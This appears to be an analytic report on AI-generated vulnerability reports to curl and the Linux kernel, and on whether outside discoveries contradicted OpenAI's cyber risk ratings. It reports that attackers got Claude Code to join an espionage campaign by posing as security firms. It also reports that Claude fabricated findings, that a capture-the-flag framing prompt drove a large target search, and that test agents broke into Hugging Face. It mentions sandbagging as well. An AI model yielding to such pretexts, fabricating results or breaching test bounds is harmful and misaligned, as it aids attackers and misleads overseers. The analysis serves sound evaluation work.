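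On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It then received fewer reports, but Stenberg mentioned in an email on 12 February that the new inbox was getting slop too. GitHub was poorly suited to handling reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March but did not resume payments.

The reports then improved, and in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16%, and many more of the rest described real bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all of them showed signs of AI use.

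When someone asked what curl had done to bring this about, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that the project had changed nothing and the tooling had changed. Curl had in fact stopped offering money a month earlier, but slop had continued after that, and maintainers of 27 other projects told him they saw the same trend.

### More real flaws than the team can handle

The improvement brought a new problem, the volume of reports. In mid-May, curl received 18 reports in 24 hours, which Stenberg compared in an email of 18 May to two months' worth two years earlier. The team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so its members could rest. In October it fixed 22 vulnerabilities in a single release, as Stenberg had announced beforehand. By comparison, it published nine in all of 2025, all of low or medium severity, according to his review of that year.

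One of the 22 was a use-after-free, the first high-severity flaw in curl since October 2023. It could let a malicious server run code on the computer of someone uploading a file. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's own scanner, so it is not an outside discovery. In his posts on curl's security, Stenberg praises the report, which included a complete environment for reproducing the attack. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours.

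Since 26 October 2026, curl's maintainers have asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, because the team no longer had the capacity to handle everything in private. More volunteers can help assess public reports, but attackers can read them too, and Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws.

Even strong models still produce overstated findings. In May someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview scanned curl's 178,000 lines and sent the team a list of five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The team spent several hours on the list and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three described limits that curl's documentation already explained. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in a collaboration with OpenAI. Stenberg's email of 12 June lists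 22 resulting issues, one of which the team was treating as a confirmed vulnerability.

Both results come from code that other AI tools had already searched for months, so fewer easy-to-find flaws were left. The results show how hard it is for a model to tell a bug from a vulnerability, a distinction that Stenberg says human reporters also get wrong.

### The Linux kernel

Kernel maintainers describe the same change. Willy Tarreau, a long-standing kernel developer quoted by Willison, recalls the kernel's security list receiving two or three reports a week around 2024 and perhaps ten a week in 2025. He attributes the whole increase to slop. In 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

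In *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, says the shift came about a month before the interview, which would be late February. He said nobody knew whether the tools had improved or more people had started using them. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February. The timing suggests that this release may have contributed, but people who report bugs rarely name the model they used, so the maintainers' records can't show which release, if any, made the difference.

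The main complaint soon became duplication. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the security list almost unmanageable because different people were finding the same things with the same tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes new kernel documentation, according to which several researchers often report the same bug on the same day. Most duplicates describe real bugs that the maintainers have already fixed or are working on, so TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* is misleading when it describes the reports as useless.

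The kernel's rules now treat bugs found with AI as public knowledge. Reporters should send a short plain-text description and a reproducer, which is a program or set of steps that triggers the bug. They must have checked the reproducer first. In *Documentation*, a change to the same guidance, Tarreau (2026) tried to define what counts as a security bug, because most of what automated tools find should go through the ordinary bug process.

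Unlike curl, the kernel maintainers don't give the share of reports that were confirmed. Kroah-Hartman's slides for a later talk, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, put the error rate of the best models at a quarter. In his own trial, a single crude request had produced 60 suspected problems with a patch for each. About two-thirds of the patches were right, and the wrong ones still pointed to a fairly real problem. These are one expert's impressions, but they suggest a much lower error rate than that of the reports curl received in 2025.

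### Hours per real flaw

Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that curl received about two reports a week in the first half of 2025, and that about 5% were genuine. Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report.

Checking a report takes between 1.5 person-hours (three people for half an hour each) and 12 (four people for three hours each). A middling case of 3.5 people for one hour each takes 3.5 person-hours. If a share *p* of reports is genuine and each report takes *h* person-hours to check, the team spends *h*/*p* person-hours on checking for each real flaw. With *p* at 5%, that is 70 person-hours in the middling case and between 30 and 240 overall, not including the time to fix the flaw.

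The table also uses the middle estimate of 3.5 hours for other periods. This is a simplification, because 2026 reports are longer but more often include a working reproducer.

| | 2019 to October 2024 | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | about 1.4 | about 2 | about 8.4 |
| Share confirmed | 15.4% | about 5% | 15 to 16% |
| Reports per real flaw | 6 to 7 | 20 | 6 to 7 |
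| Hours of checking per real flaw | 23 | 70 | 23 |
| Hours of checking per week | 5 | 7 | 29 |

The April rate of one report every 20 hours comes from Stenberg's email of 18 April. By then the team had to do a third as much checking to find a real flaw as in early 2025, but its weekly total had roughly quadrupled. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, and a single difficult report could use up all that time.

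### Why the same tools give such different results

In late 2025, people sent curl both reports that described invented functions and reports that accurately described obscure bugs, although anyone could pay for much the same models. Most reporters did not name the model they used, so better models may explain some of the difference. But the same model can produce both kinds of report, since Heelan got 8 correct reports and 28 false ones from o3 with identical instructions.

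The user decides which of these reports a maintainer sees. Heelan could recognise the true ones because he knew the code. Stenberg describes many of curl's reporters as copy-and-paste proxies who passed his questions to a chatbot and sent back its apologies. They often believed they had found a real flaw and had no way to check. In his guide to good reports, Stenberg asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person. He argues that anyone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences doesn't yet understand it well enough to report it.

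The scaffold matters for similar reasons. A chatbot given one file may report an attack that another part of the program blocks, while an agent with the whole codebase can check for this. If the agent can also build and run curl, it can try the attack before reporting it. Such a test would have ruled out the HTTP/3 report, because the crash it described never happens. XBOW's validators similarly test reported attacks on websites. Stenberg notes that making a reproducer used to be a difficult part of a researcher's work and now takes "just a prompt or two".

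Some "false" reports are disagreements about how much harm a flaw could do, and running the program can't always settle them. A reproducer can work even when curl's documentation already warns of the behaviour. In another case, curl wrongly accepted a website's certificate if the site's name began with a dot. The bug was real, but the internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, and the curl team fixed it without giving it a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which sided with curl more than four months after first contacting the project.

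The relative importance of these three factors changes over time. In 2025, only someone like Rogers, with a specialised tool, could get consistently useful results. By the spring of 2026, most strangers' reports to curl were accurate, if long-winded. Curl's reporters are unlikely to have all become experts within a few months, so better tools must have made up for much of the skill that users lacked.

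### Sorting and the word "automating"

OpenAI's High threshold refers to "automating" the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. If a model produces twenty candidates and an expert must still pick out the one that is real, the model has not automated discovery. The bottleneck is now sorting candidates instead of searching for them. In 2025 curl's maintainers did much of this sorting, spending their time on claims that the senders couldn't judge.

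However, attackers don't have to persuade a maintainer. As with exploit writing, they can test candidates on a private copy of the software and need only one that works. When a program does the testing, false candidates use only computing time. Attackers also don't care whether the manual mentions the problem or whether it deserves a CVE, which are the questions machines handle worst.

Kroah-Hartman's slides describe one such search. The user told the model that it was playing a capture-the-flag game and should write down the most serious vulnerability it could find, an instruction that took almost no skill to write. The search covered 200 targets in three days, cost $10,000, and produced 108 verified critical findings. Kroah-Hartman attributes it only to "someone", so outsiders can't check what "verified" meant.

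This reply is strong for discovery, which makes a large number of false reports poor evidence that a model is harmless. It is weaker for the rest of OpenAI's clause, because most real flaws are of little use to an attacker. Only one of the 22 vulnerabilities in curl's October release was high-severity. If 15% of reports were still genuine, that is one high-severity flaw in about 150 reports, and curl had not published another in the previous three years. Exploiting even that flaw required an upload of roughly the right size to a malicious server and a particular arrangement of memory, which varies between systems. Stenberg expected most attempts to cause only a crash.

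An automatic test can also mislead an attacker. Many recent reports to curl describe strange combinations of options that trigger a flaw but that no real application is likely to use. A private test would count these as successes, but the attacker would still have to find a victim whose software uses those options.

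## Whether the discoveries contradicted the ratings

The simplest argument that outside users proved OpenAI wrong has two premises and a conclusion:

1. By rating a model below High, OpenAI claimed that the model could not do a certain thing.
2. Outside users did that thing with the model.
3. So the rating was wrong.

The argument works only if "that thing" means the same in both premises. If it means finding an unknown flaw in real software, the second premise is true of o3 and GPT-5, and of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with an expert's help. But the first premise is false, because OpenAI never claimed that these models couldn't find such flaws. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) mentions that the company's own security agent, Aardvark, had already found new CVEs in open-source software. The document appeared two months before OpenAI first treated a model as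 High, so the company evidently saw no conflict between such discoveries and a rating below High.

If "that thing" means what the High threshold describes, the first premise is close to true. The argument then depends on whether any outside user got a released model to do everything in the definition.

### The parts of the definition

OpenAI's definition of High introduces both the end-to-end clause and the vulnerability clause with "including by". This makes it unclear whether meeting either clause is enough for a model to be High, or whether attacks must also become easier to scale as a result.

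It also allows for other ways of removing a bottleneck, such as making human hackers much faster. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, raised the concern that AI might "massively boost humans" before it automated anything. OpenAI's December 2025 restatement partly addresses this by counting a model as High if it meaningfully assists with a complex, stealthy intrusion.

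The table compares the definition with four cases in which OpenAI had rated the model below High.

| Part of the definition | o3, Linux kernel | GPT-5, XBOW | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, React | GPT-5.2, QuickJS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating | Missed: Heelan chose the code and sorted the reports | Mostly met, once people had chosen the websites | Missed: MacPherson directed the work | Met for exploit writing |
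| Discovery | Met | Met | Met jointly with MacPherson | Not tested: another model found the flaw |
| Exploitation | Not tested | Met | Partly met: a request that leaks source code | Met |
| Operationally relevant | Doubtful: few machines run ksmbd, and the timing is difficult | Unclear: XBOW did not publish severities | Unclear: popular software, medium severity | Unclear: a real but small program |
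| Hardened target | Not tested: nobody tried to get past the kernel's protections | Unclear: defences vary between websites | Not tested: MacPherson used a local set-up | Partly met: modern protections, simple program |
| Removing a bottleneck | Missed: the search still needed an expert | Partly met: testing websites in bulk | Missed: the model sped up one expert | Partly met: writing exploits |

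o3's kernel find is the easiest to reconcile with its rating. Heelan supplied the expertise that the word "automating" excludes, and he did not try to exploit the flaw. Even a critic who counts every doubtful entry against OpenAI can establish little more than discovery.

The React case even somewhat supports the rating. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High because the model was inconsistent, and it made no progress until MacPherson led it through a tester's usual steps.

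XBOW's result with GPT-5 is harder to dismiss. De Moor and Ziegler's point that the missing aid can be software is stronger than they suggest, because OpenAI's rules call for testing with the best available scaffolds. A program that assigns tasks and checks results therefore counts towards the model's capability, while an expert's help does not, because the threshold is about the bottleneck of skilled people.

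The type of flaw is only a partly convincing defense of the GPT-5 rating. XBOW attacks websites, and OpenAI considers flaws in web applications less relevant to real operations. But React2Shell and PHP2Shell were both flaws in web software that let attackers run their own code on servers.

### Why GPT-5.2 is the hardest case

GPT-5.2 wrote working exploits for QuickJS in every scenario Heelan set, with modern protections enabled and no human help. Exploit writing was the part of the vulnerability clause with the least earlier evidence. OpenAI had also made its firmest claim about this model, saying it had no plausible chance of reaching High. That same month, the company had announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

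The experiment still does not meet the definition. An agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had found the flaw, so GPT-5.2 only exploited it, and QuickJS is a much easier target than a major browser.

The missing discovery step is the smaller problem. The older GPT-5 had found 22 zero-days in open-source projects without hints, and an attacker could combine two companies' models, as Heelan did. OpenAI rates one model at a time, so its ratings don't cover such combinations.

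The choice of target matters more. Heelan was "almost certain" that an agent built on Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers, internet cameras and similar devices in less than a week each. Criminals attack such devices, so the flaws would be operationally relevant, but many of the devices have weak defences. If he is right, GPT-5.2 met OpenAI's April 2025 vulnerability clause, which does not mention hardened targets. It would not have met the December version, which requires exploits against well-defended systems.

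Heelan predicted this but did not report testing it. The public evidence therefore does not establish that GPT-5.2 was High, but it makes the claim of "no plausible chance" hard to defend.

### Was the verdict wrong?

A critic may think OpenAI reached the wrong verdict, that its tests measured too little to support one, or that it worded the threshold too loosely for anyone to prove a verdict wrong. Each complaint needs different evidence, because a verdict can be right even when the tests behind it were poor.

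The best evidence that a rating was wrong comes from the last models before the change in February 2026. Part of it is Heelan's results with GPT-5.2. On two of OpenAI's three tests, GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI kept below High, also scored close to GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as High. OpenAI can reply that GPT-5.3-Codex was clearly better at multi-step attacks.

Some outsiders also agreed with OpenAI's ratings or did not dispute them. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 fell short of High. De Moor and Ziegler did not dispute that rating, although they had a commercial reason to stress how dangerous GPT-5 was inside their product. Heelan criticised how AI companies test their models but did not argue that GPT-5.2 was High.

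The cyber ratings of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are consistent with the vulnerabilities that outside users found, and GPT-5's rating probably is too. There is too little evidence to tell whether the discoveries contradicted GPT-5.2's rating.

### Did the tests measure too little?

The complaint about the tests is much stronger. Heelan wrote in January 2026 that capture-the-flag puzzles, synthetic data and old flaws "just aren't that informative" about whether a model can find and exploit zero-days in hard targets. He asked AI companies to run their agents against software such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got. He wrote that the result could be zero exploits, as long as the number of tokens was very large.

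A search can fail because the model is weak, the testers stopped too early, or the software has few flaws left. The large budget makes it less likely that the testers stopped too early. Running several models on the same software can then show whether it had flaws to find.

XBOW's results support Heelan's view, since they showed a gap between o3 and GPT-5 that OpenAI's puzzles had not revealed. De Moor and Ziegler conclude that GPT-5 must have had much more security expertise than OpenAI's tests brought out.

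OpenAI defends its ratings by arguing that a model that fails an easier test will also fail at a real attack. This is sound only if the test is easier in every way that matters, including how much time the model is given, and if hacking skills develop together. But a model can be bad at one security task and useful at another. o3 found a flaw that kernel developers had missed, even though it could not get through a simulated network of two machines unaided.

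The defence is weakest for operating systems because none of OpenAI's three regular tests required a model to search a real operating system for unknown flaws.

Testers have since moved towards real software. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find new bugs in open-source and closed-source programs. According to OpenAI, CAISI saw it produce new results even after 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. By contrast, Pattern Labs had given GPT-5 only 50 turns per challenge in 2025.

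Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a newer test called FrontierCyber. The model must achieve a goal, such as running code on a server, against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
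| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several zero-days in the process, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, so even specialists seem to have trouble predicting which real targets will be difficult for a model. That is another reason to be cautious about inferring that a model will fail on real software because it failed at puzzles.

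The expert tests behind OpenAI's Critical verdict on Astra came close to what Heelan had asked for. However, when OpenAI announced the verdict, it did not say how many tokens the tests had used or how many attempts had failed.

### Is the threshold too vague?

The commentator on the framework thought the High cyber threshold "sounds pretty vague". OpenAI does not specify how many flaws a model must find, how often it must succeed, how much human help "automating" allows, or how well defended a "reasonably hardened" target must be. A model can therefore meet the threshold under one reading of the definition but not under another, as the example of routers and cameras shows.

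The meaning of "hardened" was also unclear in the reports on Astra. OpenAI reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but Irregular wrote that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two may have tested different products, given Astra different amounts of time, or used the word differently.

In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had recently noticed unclear wording about when High cyber capability requires safeguards for using a model inside the company. It had meant to require them only if the model could also work for long periods without human direction. The commentator had pointed out the same uncertainty ten months earlier. The wording didn't affect the threshold for a High rating, but it left outsiders unsure what the rating would commit OpenAI to.

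Some vagueness in the definition is unavoidable because OpenAI had to describe abilities that no model yet had. OpenAI backs the broad wording with exact test scores, although it often keeps the passing scores private. The definition clearly excludes some results, such as the kernel vulnerability found with o3. Its vagueness matters mainly for models close to the threshold, such as GPT-5.2.

### Can anything prove a rating wrong?

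OpenAI warns that its test results are lower bounds, so whenever an outsider gets more out of a model than OpenAI did, the company can reply that it had said this might happen. If that were always a valid reply, nothing could count as evidence against a rating.

But a test score shows the minimum a model can do, while a rating below High means that the model can't reach the threshold even if someone elicits its abilities better. The commentator objects that evaluations give a lower bound when "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities". To get an upper bound, the developer has to add a safety buffer, a cautious estimate of how far better elicitation could raise the score.

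Suppose a model needs 60% on some test to count as High, and testers expect better scaffolds to at most double its score. A score of 25% then supports a rating below High, because doubling it gives only 50%, but a score of 40% does not, because doubling it gives 80%. In general, a score supports a rating below the threshold only if *s* × *g* < *T*, where *s* is the measured score, *g* is the largest factor by which better elicitation could plausibly raise it, and *T* is the score that the threshold requires.

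OpenAI writes that it takes this uncertainty into account, but it does not say how large an allowance it makes. Under its framework, OpenAI may assume "a conservative upper bound" on a model's true score if the model sandbags, meaning that it does worse in tests than it would in real use. The framework has no matching rule for cases in which testers fail to bring out what the model can do.

Choosing *g* is difficult. In the study of a university network, a better scaffold multiplied GPT-5's score by about 2.7 on the network but by only about 1.06 on puzzles. A buffer based on the puzzles would have been far too small for the real network.

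OpenAI's warning therefore explains how a rating could be wrong, but an outsider could still refute one. They could do this by choosing a set of widely used, well-defended programs in advance, running the released model on them without expert help, and regularly getting working exploits at a price criminals could afford. None of the four cases in the first table meets all of these conditions.

Since February 2026, OpenAI has treated a model as High in cybersecurity if the company can't rule out that it is. A critic can now challenge a lower rating with good evidence that the model might be High, rather than having to prove that it is.

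### The rating as a claim about harm

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. On this reading, a rating below High is a prediction that the model won't significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe. Finding a zero-day in a file server that few people use, or hundreds of flaws in company websites, does not count against that prediction.

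In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI separates sustained campaigns of espionage, disruption or large-scale financial damage from ordinary abuse such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, and it assesses risk by looking at whole campaigns instead of single actions. This is a reasonable way to think about catastrophe, but it makes the rating much less useful to a hospital worried about ransomware.

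None of the outside discoveries led to publicly known harm close to the scale in OpenAI's definition. This only weakly supports the ratings, because researchers who report flaws are trying to prevent harm, and a model may be able to contribute to a disaster long before anyone uses it that way.

The commentator thought cyber misuse was relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company could then withdraw the model. This is a good reason to expect some warning before a catastrophe. It is less reassuring about vulnerabilities, since withdrawing a model does not remove the exploits it has already written.

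### What attackers have done with released models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for legitimate security firms. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

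Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting to exploit a flaw or deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes.

The campaign is weak evidence that attackers were finding zero-days with AI. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools and did little advanced exploit development, and Anthropic does not describe any of the flaws as zero-days. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. The operators had to check everything it reported, much as curl's maintainers had to check chatbot reports that year.

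The campaign bears more directly on the other half of OpenAI's definition, automating whole attacks. It targeted about 30 organisations with little human effort, which looks much like removing a bottleneck. It did not contradict any rating of Claude, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold. But Anthropic believes the case probably reflects what leading models generally could do. If so, it casts some doubt on OpenAI's rating of GPT-5 from the month before.

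That inference is weakly supported. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, and the main GPT-5 model had failed on every simulated network without help. Anthropic also published no logs that outsiders could use to check the 80 to 90% figure, and it calls Claude's fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Clearer evidence about zero-days came in May 2026. Google announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second identity check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it against many victims. Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering the exploit first, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals'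 own mistakes probably hindered them.

Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit. The clues included an invented severity score and textbook formatting in the code. These clues are better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

The case does not count against any particular rating. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) notes that Google did not identify the model and did not believe it was Gemini. Google also thought Claude Mythos unlikely, according to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*. The criminals could have used a model rated below High, bypassed the safeguards of a model rated High, or run an open model with no rating. Still, they evidently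 considered the flaw worth using, which is good evidence that it was operationally relevant.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this as part of a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. Security Affairs' *Google warns artificial intelligence is accelerating cyberattacks and zero-day exploits* quotes Google's finding that groups linked to China and North Korea have shown significant interest in using AI to find vulnerabilities. That interest doesn't show that they have succeeded, and one exploit is far fewer than the hundreds of flaws that defenders have reported. But Google can count only the cases it catches, and a careful attacker would remove the telltale formatting.

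### Ratings after release

Most of OpenAI's rules apply before a model's release, but customers can make discoveries with the model only afterward. OpenAI must test a model before deploying it. It must test again if an update could plausibly reach a threshold, or if OpenAI significantly changes the conditions of use, for example by letting customers train the model further. These rules don't require a new test when a customer builds a new scaffold.

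OpenAI promises to watch for better elicitation techniques and to "reassess our evaluations as needed", but it decides when that is needed. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, but that doesn't help with a model rated below High, which never needed those safeguards. OpenAI bases its judgements on everything it knows, so it can change a rating because of outside evidence, but the framework does not expressly require it to.

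OpenAI stood by its earlier cyber ratings. In February 2026, after both XBOW and Heelan had published their results, it repeated that previous models had missed the threshold on at least one of its tests. OpenAI has revised what it published about a model in another case. It changed the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publication to clarify how it had tested the model's alignment, according to the card's change log.

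When OpenAI first treated a model as High that month, its stated reason was that GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three of the company's own tests. It did not cite outside discoveries as a reason, and mentioned the new bugs CAISI had found only in the system card's section on safeguards, as support for helping defenders find and fix flaws. OpenAI's warning in December 2025 had also relied on test scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that models could work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks more practical. For Astra, OpenAI cited internal evaluations and expert assessments.

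Outside discoveries may still have influenced the ratings. OpenAI writes that its leaders considered "other relevant evidence" besides test scores when they rated earlier models, but it does not say what that evidence was.

In the summer of 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives this incident and the early results from Astra as reasons to go beyond its existing framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting that framework. The break-in involved an unreleased model that OpenAI was running itself, so it sets no precedent for changing the framework in response to customers' discoveries.

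A rule for responding to outside evidence would have mattered most for GPT-5.2. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex about two months later, but this did not change the safeguards on GPT-5.2 while customers could still use it. OpenAI could, for example, commit to repeating its tests whenever someone publishes a scaffold that greatly improves a released model's performance. Testing with XBOW's private platform would require the firm's cooperation, but Heelan had put his code online, so OpenAI could have used it immediately.
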